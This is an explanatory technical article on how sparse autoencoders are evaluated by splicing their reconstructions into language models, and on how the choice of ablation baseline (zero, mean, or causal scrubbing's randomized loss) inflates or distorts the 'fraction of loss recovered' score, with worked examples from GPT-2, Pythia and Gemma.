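# Fraction of loss recovered and the choice of ablation baseline when sparse autoencoders are spliced into language models

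## What is measured when a sparse autoencoder is spliced into a language model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to study a larger one. It takes a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes at some point inside it, and rebuilds them as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection. Researchers also call the SAE a dictionary, after this collection, and they hope that people can name many of the individual patterns. The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, so a common test puts them into the running model in place of the originals and measures how much worse the model then predicts text. Papers usually report the result as a percentage of "loss recovered", often close to 99%. The meaning of this percentage depends on which baseline counts as zero percent, and researchers have used more than one.

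### Loss, nats and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p over many positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats. Full certainty in the right token gives a loss of 0 nats, a probability of one half gives about 0.69, and a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens gives about 10.8. The loss can be even higher if the model gives the right token less probability than a uniform guess would.

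*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early application of sparse autoencoders to language models at the AI company Anthropic, gives an example that can be computed by hand. There are four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for the first kind only, the model assigns probability 1 to the correct token a quarter of the time and splits probability equally among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82 nats. If it fires for two of the kinds, the model always splits probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, in which one neuron represents two unrelated kinds of text, although its loss is only 0.13 nats lower.

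Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3.0 nats is a perplexity of about 20, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Adding a fixed amount to the loss multiplies the perplexity by a fixed factor, so an extra 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10.5 percent, whatever the starting point.

### The residual stream and the three kinds of site

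Nearly all current language models are transformers. Most work on sparse autoencoders describes this architecture the way *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. It then applies alternating attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes a new vector, and adds it to the current one. The running sum, which is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, is called the residual stream. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final sum.

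This gives three kinds of place, or site, at which to take activations: the output of an attention layer, the output of an MLP layer, and the residual stream itself. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries at all three, at several depths, in the models Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. (Sites vary a little in the details. Bricken and colleagues took the activations of the neurons inside the MLP layer, before the layer adds anything to the stream.)

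The test depends heavily on where the autoencoder is spliced in. Replacing one MLP output changes a single term in the residual stream's sum, and the embedding and all the other layers' outputs bypass the autoencoder. If the autoencoder instead replaces the residual stream halfway through the model, it replaces the whole sum, so everything the first half computed must pass through it.

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

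Activations are hard to interpret neuron by neuron because most neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They explain this by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. If only a few features are present in any piece of text, it should be possible to find these directions and write each activation as a sum of just a few of them.

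The autoencoder attempts this in two steps. Given an activation vector x, the encoder computes one number for each feature in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

where W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned constant vectors (biases), and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The decoder then adds up the active features, each a fixed direction scaled by its number, and puts back the constant c:

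x̂ = Df + c

The columns of D are the feature directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation vector has numbers. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) started with 46,080 features for activations of 768 numbers. The average number of active features per activation, called L0, was about 69 in one of their standard dictionaries.

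Training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on activity, usually the sum of the feature activations (the L1 norm) times a coefficient λ. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also makes activations too small, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues show with a dictionary of a single feature and λ = 1. The value to reconstruct is 1, but (1 − f)² + f is smallest at f = ½, so the trained dictionary returns half the correct value even though it could return exactly 1. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoid the penalty by using a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the others to zero. This leaves squared error as the main training objective.

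Neither recipe uses next-token prediction. Bricken and colleagues point out that a dictionary's effect on the model's output can therefore serve as a check, since the dictionary was not trained on it.

### The splice, step by step

Suppose a sparse autoencoder is trained on the residual stream just before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI released in 2019. The evaluator runs the model on a passage of text up to that point, which yields a vector x of 768 numbers at each token position. The encoder turns each x into feature activations, almost all of them zero, and the decoder turns those into a reconstruction, x̂. The evaluator replaces x with x̂ at every position and runs the remaining layers as usual. The spliced loss is the average of −ln p over the evaluation text, where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. The clean loss is the same average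 for the unmodified model.

The model's weights stay fixed, so later layers cannot adapt to the reconstructions. Attention layers after the splice combine information across positions, so a bad reconstruction at one token can also harm predictions at later tokens.

Papers differ in the text they use to average the loss. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cut paragraphs off at 128 tokens and average only over positions where the next token is real text, not padding added to bring short texts up to a common length. Braun and colleagues evaluate on 500 passages from a web-text dataset.

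Delta loss is the spliced loss minus the clean loss. Braun and colleagues call it the cross-entropy loss increase, Gao and colleagues call it delta cross-entropy, and Delisle and Tan call it splice cost. The subtraction is necessary because even a perfect dictionary would leave the loss at its clean value, which is well above zero for any real model on real text.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues write CE(φ) for the model's average loss when the output of a function φ replaces the activations at the site. The clean loss is CE of the function that returns its input unchanged, and the spliced loss is CE of the autoencoder. φ can also be a cruder function, such as one that always returns the zero vector. Crude replacements like this are called ablations, and the loss under an ablation sets the zero point of the percentage score.

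### Why squared error is not enough

The splice is useful even though squared error takes little compute and training already minimises it. Squared error counts a miss of a given size the same in every direction, but the model's output depends heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others.

Braun and colleagues found a direction of the second kind in GPT-2 small, before layer 10. The activations vary more along it than along any other direction, mainly because of huge values at the first token. At all later positions, they replaced the component along this direction with the component from a different text, and the predictions barely changed. The KL divergence, which measures how much the altered next-token probabilities differ from the original ones, was 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 directions they tried. A standard dictionary still uses features to reconstruct this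 direction accurately, because doing so lowers its squared error.

A high explained variance can also hide errors in small components of the activations. In the middle layer of the model Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that a single direction holds about 99.9 percent of the variance of the activations. Their dictionaries explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but leave 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained, because everything outside it amounts to only about a tenth of a percent of the total. Running the model with the reconstruction in place can show whether the missing third matters for prediction, which variance figures alone cannot.

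*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, even in two dimensions, two reconstructions of the same data can have equal squared error and equal L0 while each preserves a coordinate that the other damages. If the rest of the model depends on only one of the coordinates, only the reconstruction that damages that coordinate is harmful.

The clearest example of squared error and loss diverging in practice is a dictionary that Braun and colleagues trained "end to end", to match the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. At layer 6 it raised the loss by 0.144 nats, against 0.145 for a standard dictionary, and used 27.5 active features instead of 69.4. Yet its reconstructions were very poor by squared error. After the first token, they were on average only 31 percent as long as the original vectors, compared with 92 percent for the standard dictionary. The model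 can still predict about as well from these shorter vectors partly because each layer rescales its input before using it. The activations in later layers also stayed much further from the originals, so the model may have reached similar predictions by a different computation, a difference that the spliced loss does not measure.

Replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with a standard sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changes the model's predictions significantly more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed this earlier result in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, but suspected that the comparison was misleading, because uniformly random points spread evenly in all directions and real activations do not. When they drew the random directions from a distribution shaped like the real activations, most of the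 discrepancy disappeared at layer 6, though the results varied considerably between layers. On this evidence, the reconstruction errors are probably not unusually harmful, but their direction clearly matters as well as their size.

Squared error is still a reasonable guide to the spliced loss when comparing dictionaries of the same kind, but it can mislead when comparing different kinds. Gao and colleagues found that when L0 is fixed and only dictionary size varies, delta loss follows squared error along a clean power law. At the same squared error, however, their TopK dictionaries gave a lower spliced loss than the alternatives. Many papers report both measures. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reports relative reconstruction error and loss recovered for the same residual-stream site.

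### Is 0.2 nats a small loss?

To compare the measures, suppose that a model has a clean loss of 3.0 nats on some evaluation text, and that splicing in a dictionary at one site raises the loss to 3.2. Suppose we also try three uninformative replacements at the same site: the zero vector, the average activation, and the constant vector that gives the lowest loss.

| Activations at the site | Loss in nats | Perplexity |
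|---|---|---|
| Original (clean) | 3.0 | 20 |
| Dictionary's reconstruction (spliced) | 3.2 | 25 |
| Best constant vector (optimal ablation) | 6.0 | 403 |
| Average activation (mean ablation) | 7.0 | 1,097 |
| Zero vector (zero ablation) | 13.0 | about 442,000 |

The first two rows are close to real values. Braun and colleagues measured a clean loss of 3.139 for GPT-2 small, and the three dictionaries they compared most closely at layer 6 raised it by 0.125 to 0.145.

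The delta loss is 0.2 nats, only 2 percent of the 10 nats that the zero vector adds. Perplexity rises by 22 percent, and the typical probability that the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) drops from about 5.0 to about 4.1 percent. Delisle and Tan mention that removing one especially influential feature from a GPT-2 dictionary can raise perplexity by 17 percent, which is a loss increase of about 0.16 nats, somewhat less than the increase from the invented dictionary.

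Gao and colleagues remark that raw loss numbers are hard to interpret because they give no absolute sense of how good a reconstruction is. Researchers have usually addressed this by dividing the delta loss by the increase in loss that a cruder replacement would cause. The table lists three possible divisors.

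## How is the fraction of loss recovered defined, and where did it come from?

The usual divisor is the loss increase that the zero vector causes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write the resulting score, the fraction of loss recovered, as

1 − [CE(x̂∘f) − CE(Id)] / [CE(ζ) − CE(Id)]

where x̂∘f is the dictionary, Id leaves the activations unchanged, and ζ sets them to zero. The numerator is the delta loss. The denominator is the ablation gap, the amount by which the loss rises when an uninformative replacement takes the place of the activations. That replacement is the ablation baseline, and here it is the zero vector.

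In the invented example, the delta loss is 0.2 nats and the ablation gap is 10 nats, so the score is 1 − 0.2/10, or 98 percent. The word "recovered" makes sense if we start from the damaged model. Zeroing the activations raises the loss by 10 nats, and replacing the zeros with the reconstruction lowers it by 9.8.

### Scores below 0 and above 100 percent

A dictionary that always outputs the zero vector scores 0 percent, and one that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 100 percent. Because the score depends only on the average loss, a dictionary with poor reconstructions can also score 100 percent if its errors don't matter for prediction, or if improvements on some tokens cancel out harm on others.

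The formula also doesn't limit the score to between 0 and 100 percent. The score is negative whenever the reconstruction raises the loss more than the zero vector does. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained one such dictionary on the attention output in layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B. It had only 0.3 active features per token on average. Its reconstructions raised the loss from 1.9699 to 2.0058 nats, while the zero vector raised it to 2.0046, so the score was about −3.5 percent.

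Scores exceed 100 percent when the spliced model has a lower loss than the original. At the attention output in layer 27 of Gemma-7B, one dictionary lowered the loss from 2.5426 to 2.3971 nats and scored 127 percent. The researchers found that the text they had used to train the dictionary differed from Gemma's training data, and that even replacing the activations at this site with their mean lowered the loss. Two other dictionaries at the same site scored 121 and 122 percent, even though their L0 rounded to 0.0, meaning that each output the same vector almost all the time. A score above 100 percent is therefore not a sign of an unusually good dictionary, but a reason to check the site and the evaluation text.

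The formula gives meaningless scores if zeroing the activations improves the model. Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 nats, the zero-ablation loss is 2.9 and the spliced loss is 3.2. The ablation gap is then −0.1 nats, and the dictionary scores 300 percent even though it makes the model worse.

### Causal scrubbing and the randomized loss

An earlier "percentage of loss recovered" appears in *Causal scrubbing* (2022), in which researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to test explanations of a model's behaviour. An explanation, in their sense, says which activations inside the model matter for the behaviour and what information each one carries. The test replaces activations with ones the model computed on other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. If the explanation treats an activation as irrelevant, any other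 input will do. The evaluator then compares the loss of this "scrubbed" model with the original loss:

(randomized loss − scrubbed loss) / (randomized loss − original loss)

To get the randomized loss, the evaluator keeps the model's outputs but shuffles the correct answers among them, so that the model's guess about one input is scored against the answer to another. The researchers chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses. Someone with no idea could propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs. Scrubbing under that proposal gives exactly the randomized loss, so an empty explanation scores 0 percent.

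This zero point is a higher loss than uninformed guessing would give. Suppose a task has two equally common answers and the model always gives the right one a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.11 nats. After shuffling, half of the answers no longer match, and the loss rises to 1.20 nats. A scrubbed model with no information about which answer was right could give each a probability of one half. Its loss would be 0.69 nats, so it would score about 46 percent.

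*Causal scrubbing* describes the percentage as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses and warns that it is "not very meaningful as a fraction". A score nearer 100 percent means that the explanation's predictions are more consistent with the model, but the 46 percent in the two-answer example does not mean that someone has explained nearly half of anything.

The researchers also considered comparing the full distribution of the model's behaviour under scrubbing with the original distribution, but they preferred average loss. Part of a model's behaviour may be noise, and an explanation would have to account for that noise to match the full distribution. For example, a randomly initialised model does nothing interesting, but its exact outputs would still need explaining.

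The randomized loss depends only on the model's outputs and the correct answers, so it is the same whichever part of the model an explanation covers. Zero ablation works differently, since each site has its own zero-ablation loss. (The Redwood researchers in fact argued against zero and mean ablation as ways of testing whether a component matters.)

### Seventy-nine percent of one MLP layer

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues used the same arithmetic with zero ablation as the baseline. They wanted to know how much of an MLP layer their dictionary's features explained, which they called the question they were least able to answer. Their model had one attention layer followed by one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They replaced the neurons' activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and compared the rise in loss with the rise from setting all 512 activations to zero.

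For the dictionary they studied most closely, which had 4,096 features, the first rise was 21 percent of the second, so they reported that the features recovered 79 percent of the loss reduction provided by the MLP layer. A dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 percent.

Zero is a natural reference in this model. If all 512 activations are zero, the MLP layer adds nothing to the residual stream, or at most a fixed vector, and the embedding and the attention layer's output remain. The ablation gap then measures how much the finished model relies on its MLP layer. Zero is also an ordinary value for these neurons, because each one passes through a ReLU and outputs exactly zero whenever it is off. (All 512 being off at once may still be very unusual.)

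Even here, the gap probably overstates the MLP layer's contribution, because the embedding and the attention layer learned to work alongside it. A model trained from the start without the MLP would probably learn to close part of the gap.

Bricken and colleagues advised readers to take the numbers with "a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of features, with each further percentage point of loss recovered needing more features than the last. Their two dictionaries fit this expectation. The larger has 32 times as many features, but the unrecovered share of the loss falls only from 21 to 5.5 percent, roughly a factor of four.

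The researchers also doubted that every feature was interpretable. The splice uses all of the active features, including those that nobody can explain, so the 79 percent figure estimates how much the dictionary preserves, not how much people understand. A stricter test would replace each feature's activation with a prediction based on a written explanation of that feature. The researchers estimated that using a large language model to make these predictions for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at the prices of the time.

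They nevertheless thought the 79 percent measured something real, because individual features had the effects expected from their interpretations. For instance, removing a feature that responds to Arabic script made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the features in understandable ways, but it does not show how much of the 79 percent comes from features like these.

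### From one layer to the residual stream

Rajamanoharan and colleagues took the measure from Bricken and colleagues and wrote it in the general form given above, which allows the splice at any site. They used it to test gated sparse autoencoders, which separate detecting which features are active from estimating how strongly each is active. One set of dictionaries reconstructed the MLP neurons of another one-layer model, the closest match to Bricken and colleagues' setting. The rest, for Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, covered all three kinds of site.

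The formula stayed the same across these sites, but the meaning of a 0 percent score changed. Zeroing an MLP output in a deep model removes only one layer's contribution, while zeroing the residual stream removes everything computed so far. The later layers then receive a zero vector at every position, so their predictions cannot depend on the text.

The researchers' results for Gemma-7B, whose clean loss was 2.54 nats, show how much this matters:

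| Layer | Zero-ablation loss, residual stream | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.15 | 2.78 | 2.73 |
| 13 | 30.36 | 2.59 | 2.56 |
| 20 | 19.59 | 2.69 | 2.57 |
| 27 | 12.45 | 26.11 | 3.08 |

Layer 27 is the model's last layer, so zeroing the residual stream there leaves nothing to compute a prediction from. The resulting loss of 12.45 nats is what a uniform guess over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give. Zeroing the residual stream at the three earlier layers gives an even higher loss.

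Removing a single layer's attention or MLP output usually raises the loss much less than removing the residual stream. Removing the attention output of layer 13 raises it by only 0.014 nats, presumably because the rest of the model can do without that output on most text. The MLP output of layer 27 is an exception, with an increase of more than 23 nats. In Pythia-2.8B, which has a clean loss of 1.97 nats, the same researchers measured zero-ablation losses between 10.5 and 27.9 nats for the residual stream and no higher than 2.11 nats for any MLP or attention output.

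When the ablation gap is very small, tiny differences in loss become large differences in the fraction recovered. The attention output in layer 28 of Pythia-2.8B has an ablation gap of about 0.006 nats. The weakest dictionary reported for that layer scored 50 percent and the strongest 78 percent, but their spliced losses differed by only 0.0017 nats.

### Why the gated autoencoder researchers kept zero

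The researchers who introduced gated sparse autoencoders did not think zero was a particularly good baseline. They used it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and partly because it is easier to explain than a mean, which requires specifying the data to average over. At least one of them preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream, where zeroing does a lot of damage.

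The choice of baseline made little difference to their main question, whether gated dictionaries beat standard ones. At a given site, with the same model and evaluation text, every dictionary has the same ablation gap, so the score is a fixed rescaling of the delta loss. Any other baseline with a positive gap would rank the dictionaries in the same order.

The baseline affects how large a difference looks. In the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a gated dictionary with 28.0 active features on average and a standard one with 27.8. The gated dictionary recovers 98.5 percent of the loss and the standard one 97.2 percent, which sound almost equal. But the delta loss is 0.49 nats for the standard dictionary, nearly twice the 0.25 nats for the gated one, even though the standard dictionary has 50 percent more features in total.

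The paper's tables list the clean, spliced and zero-ablation losses next to each percentage, so readers can calculate the delta loss or divide it by a gap of their own choosing. Later in 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues revised the paper for the NeurIPS conference as *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. This version describes the measure in words in the main text and moves the formal definition to an appendix, along with a discussion of the measure's shortcomings and alternatives to it.

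Keeping zero ablation as the baseline for continuity was reasonable when comparing dictionaries at one site. Scores are much less comparable across sites, or with the original 79 percent, because the gap between the loss under zero ablation and the model's normal loss changes with the site. A dictionary that added 0.2 nats of loss at layer 13 of Gemma-7B would score 99.3 percent in the residual stream and about −1,300 percent at the attention output.

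## Why does ablating to zero push scores toward 99 percent?

The score is 1 − Δ/G, where Δ is the delta loss and G is the ablation gap. A dictionary therefore scores at least 99 percent whenever it adds no more than a hundredth of the gap to the loss. If zeroing the activations raises the loss by 10 nats, as in the invented example, the dictionary can add up to 0.1 nats and still score 99 percent. If zeroing raised the loss by only 1 nat, the limit would be 0.01 nats.

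| Delta loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity | Score with a gap of 10 | Gap of 4 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 99.5% | 98.75% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 98% | 95% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 95% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 172% | 90% | 75% | 0% |

Within each row, the added loss is the same and only the divisor changes. In this invented example, the divisor is the gap of 10 nats for zero ablation and 4 nats for mean ablation. A dictionary that adds 1 nat of loss nearly triples the model's perplexity, yet it scores 90 percent in the zero-ablation column.

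Real gaps can be much larger than 10 nats. In the residual stream at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, the gap is 27.8 nats. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a standard dictionary there with 14.3 active features per token. It raised the loss from 2.54 to 3.44 nats, which multiplies the perplexity by about 2.5, yet it scored 96.8 percent. A gated dictionary with 13.1 active features per token added only 0.21 nats and scored 99.25 percent.

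Gao and colleagues objected in 2024 that zeroing the residual stream causes such a high loss that even a very poor explanation of the model's behaviour can score well. They reported their own GPT-4 dictionary's score of 98.2 percent in a footnote. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still zero the residual stream to set the bottom of the scale. The second also divides the KL divergence by its value under zero ablation, so a large denominator can make that score look better in the same way.

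### What later layers do with a vector of zeros

The layers after the splice learned to process activations from real text, and a stream of zeros is unlike any of these. In a model with bias terms, such as Pythia-2.8B, each layer still adds something to the zeros, because its biases don't depend on the input. The next layer rescales whatever it receives to the usual size and processes it as it would any other input. Since every position holds the same vector, the model makes the same prediction everywhere, and training did nothing to make that prediction sensible.

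The loss of a fixed prediction has a simple form. Suppose token i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the evaluation text, and the model always gives it probability qᵢ. The average loss is then

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the token frequencies and KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence between the frequencies and the prediction, which is never negative. The lowest possible loss is H(p), for a model that gives every token its overall frequency. A uniform guess costs ln V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and a confidently wrong prediction can cost far more.

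Zeroing the residual stream raises a model's loss to roughly that of a uniform guess at some sites and far above it at others. At layers 12 and 20 of Pythia-2.8B, the zero-ablation losses are 10.66 and 10.46 nats, slightly below the 10.8 nats of a uniform guess over its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. But at layer 28 the loss is 27.87 nats, and at layer 13 of Gemma-7B it is 30.36. A loss of 30.36 nats means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in 15 trillion, whereas a uniform guess over Gemma's vocabulary would give it one in 256,000.

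(The Gemma figures are a little puzzling. Gemma's layers have no bias terms, so zeros at every position should stay zeros up to the output and produce exactly a uniform guess, as they do at the last layer. The higher losses at earlier layers suggest that something nonzero remained, perhaps the activation at the first position, which evaluators often leave alone. That position normally holds the same start marker for every text, so the predictions would still not depend on the text.)

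A uniform guess ignores even the fact that some tokens are far more common than others. To estimate the loss of a model that knows only token frequencies, we can use Zipf's law, the rough regularity that the r-th most common word occurs in proportion to 1/r. It gives an entropy of about 7.6 nats for 50,000 tokens and 8.5 nats for 256,000. The true value depends on the text and would be lower for a narrow subject. Neither guess uses any of the preceding words, but both would score surprisingly well at some sites if a splice reduced the model to them:

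| Residual-stream site | Zero-ablation loss | Score of a uniform guess | Score of a word-frequency guess (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 6 | 16.15 | 27% | 56% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 13 | 30.36 | 64% | 79% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20 | 19.59 | 42% | 65% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 27 | 12.45 | 0% | 40% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 20 | 10.46 | −4% | 34% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 28 | 27.87 | 66% | 78% |

At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, everything the model gains from reading the text, from simple use of the previous word to long-range inference, fits into roughly the top fifth of the scale. A very good dictionary can score in the high nineties there, and one of the gated dictionaries at this layer adds only 0.07 nats to the loss. But the percentage makes it hard to tell such a dictionary from a mediocre one.

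Another part of the gap may come from a few very large activations. Delisle and Tan review earlier findings that some values in the residual stream are far larger than the rest, often barely depend on the input, and draw attention toward the tokens that carry them. Removing the individual weights that produce these values can severely degrade a model. Zeroing the stream also removes these values, so some of a dictionary's score probably comes from restoring a nearly fixed quantity that carries little information about the text.

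The same activations also inflate variance explained because, as with loss recovered, most of the denominator is easy to restore. If one direction holds a share w of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. Delisle and Tan found that this formula held to within 0.2 percent in the models they measured, and that the factor was about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

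*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces activations with their mean over a batch of text rather than with zeros, partly because zeros push the network away from its normal activations and exaggerate the effect of the ablation. It also argues that zeros can destabilise rotary position embeddings, which encode token order by rotating vectors inside the attention layers. This second argument is less convincing when the whole stream is zero, because attention then receives the same content at every position, however it rotates the vectors.

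### GPT-2 as an explanation of GPT-4

In 2024, Leo Gao of OpenAI guessed that GPT-2 would probably recover about 90 percent of GPT-4's loss if zero ablation were the baseline, although it accounts for only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. If he is right, a sparse autoencoder could score about 90 percent even if splicing it into GPT-4 left a model that predicted text no better than GPT-2.

Gao did not measure this, but a rough calculation can check the guess. GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.14 nats on web text. If the zero-ablation loss is 13 nats, as in the invented example, and we ignore the differences in how GPT-2 and GPT-4 divide text into tokens, GPT-2 small scores at least 90 percent as long as GPT-4's loss on the same text is about 2.0 nats or more. The larger versions of GPT-2 would reach 90 percent even if GPT-4's loss were somewhat lower.

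Even when compared with an impossible model that predicts every token with certainty and has a loss of 0, GPT-2 small would recover (13 − 3.14)/13, or 76 percent, of the loss from a baseline of 13 nats. With the 30.36 nats measured at layer 13 of Gemma-7B as the baseline, it would recover 90 percent.

A high percentage is easy to reach because every nat of loss counts equally. Early in training, a language model reduces its loss by learning simple facts, such as which words are common and which pairs of words go together. Later improvements in capability reduce the loss much less. When the baseline lacks even the simple facts, the percentage includes all the loss that GPT-2 recovers by using them.

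### A score of 72 percent and a constant guess

Causal scrubbing uses a different baseline, the randomized loss, but one of its first applications had the same problem. Researchers at Redwood Research studied a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They thought certain attention heads checked whether the string began with an opening parenthesis and had equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while another head checked that no parenthesis closed before it had opened. They tested nine versions of this explanation, some more detailed than others.

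The unmodified model was almost perfect on the test strings, with a loss of 0.0003 nats. Shuffling the labels raised the loss to 4.30 nats, which became the zero point. Their most complete hypothesis, which covered both checks in detail, had a loss of 1.22 nats, so they reported that it recovered 72 percent. (A later comment from the researchers gives both 72 and 80 percent for this result, but the original table and the arithmetic support 72.)

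Only 26 percent of the test strings were balanced. A program that never looked at the string, and always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26, would have a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573 nats

which is less than half the loss under the hypothesis. On the researchers' own scale, this constant guess recovers 87 percent. Five of the nine hypotheses in their table had a higher loss than the constant guess, with scores between 72 and 84 percent. Of the other four, only the one that scored 93 percent was clearly better than the guess, given the reported standard errors.

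The baseline was so high because the model is extremely confident. After shuffling, about 39 percent of the labels no longer match the model's answers, so a loss of 4.30 nats works out to about 11 nats per mismatch, which is more than a constant guess incurs on any example.

The researchers acknowledged that they should probably have included the constant guess in their table, but argued that the explanation was still meaningful. The replacement activations come from real inputs, so they keep their normal spread, and the scrubbed model stays confident even when it is wrong. The researchers expected that simply rescaling the model's outputs to minimize loss would do much better than the constant guess.

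Their table supports this. The scrubbed model was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced". Giving each of the scrubbed model's answers a probability of 0.82 would produce a loss of 0.47 nats, lower than the constant guess's 0.573. The accuracy figures therefore show that the explanation captures something about how the model tells the strings apart. The 72 percent score doesn't show this, because a guess that uses no information about the string scores 15 points higher.

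One critic replied that it is fine to evaluate models in ways that leave them worse than a constant, but that others have little reason to care about such numbers without extensive justification. Some months after the work appeared, one of the researchers wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers from causal scrubbing.

### Scores from different sites

Splicing the hypothetical dictionary into the residual stream raises the loss by 0.2 nats, and it scores 98 percent. If zeroing one MLP output in the same model raises the loss by only 0.3 nats, a second dictionary that adds 0.05 nats when spliced in there scores 1 − 0.05/0.3, or 83 percent. The first dictionary scores 15 points higher even though it raises the loss by four times as much.

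The published results contain much larger reversals. A gated dictionary for the attention output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B added 0.006 nats to the loss and scored 80.2 percent. The standard dictionary at layer 13 of the residual stream, the one that multiplied the perplexity by 2.5, added about 150 times as much loss and scored 96.8 percent. Reversals also occur between residual-stream sites within one model. In Pythia-2.8B, a standard dictionary at layer 28 added 0.66 nats and scored 97.4 percent, while a gated one at layer 20 added 0.34 nats and scored 96.1 percent.

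Delta loss alone may not rank these dictionaries correctly, because replacing the whole residual stream is harder than replacing one term of it. Adding only 0.006 nats when replacing the attention output is unimpressive if deleting that output altogether adds only 0.03. Dividing by the ablation gap is an attempt to correct for this difference in difficulty.

The correction is reasonable only if the gap measures how much useful information passes through a site. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, the zeroed model's loss is 17.9 nats worse than a uniform guess, which accounts for most of the 27.8-nat gap. Those 17.9 nats reflect how confidently the zeroed model makes wrong predictions. Such a gap is a poor guide to how hard the site is to reconstruct, so neither the score nor the delta loss can establish which of two dictionaries at different sites is better.

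### Why the baseline does not change a ranking at one site

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* could answer Gao's objection for its own purposes, because changing the baseline at any one site only rescales the scores.

To prove it, let C be the clean loss and A the ablation baseline's loss for one model, one site and one evaluation text. A dictionary with spliced loss L has the score

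S = 1 − (L − C)/(A − C) = (A − L)/(A − C)

C and A are the same for every dictionary in the comparison, so S is a linear function of L. For two dictionaries with losses L₁ and L₂,

S₁ − S₂ = (L₂ − L₁)/(A − C)

If A is greater than C, the dictionary with the lower loss has the higher score. Replacing A with any other baseline loss above C multiplies every difference between scores by the same positive factor, so the ranking of dictionaries doesn't change. An improvement three times as large as another in nats is also three times as large in percentage points under every such baseline. A graph of score against the number of active features keeps its shape, and only the labels on the vertical axis change.

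The proof covers comparisons, but people also use the score to judge a single dictionary. For example, *C²R* (2026) tests a new training method on several kinds of dictionary and reports full loss recovery for all but one. From this and a KL score, it concludes that dictionaries trained this way keep "strictly adhering to the original model's behavior". With a gap of 10 nats, a score that rounds to 1.00 allows a loss increase of up to 0.05 nats. The KL score is better evidence because it compares whole distributions rather than just average losses, but a KL score near 1 can also hide a substantial change if its denominator is very large.

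A similar doubt applies to claims that two results are close. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained dictionaries with baselines that freeze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and train the rest. These baselines do only modestly worse on normalized cross-entropy and KL scores. Random features may reconstruct activations nearly as well as learned ones, or a long scale may make a considerable difference look small. The loss increases in nats would help distinguish these explanations.

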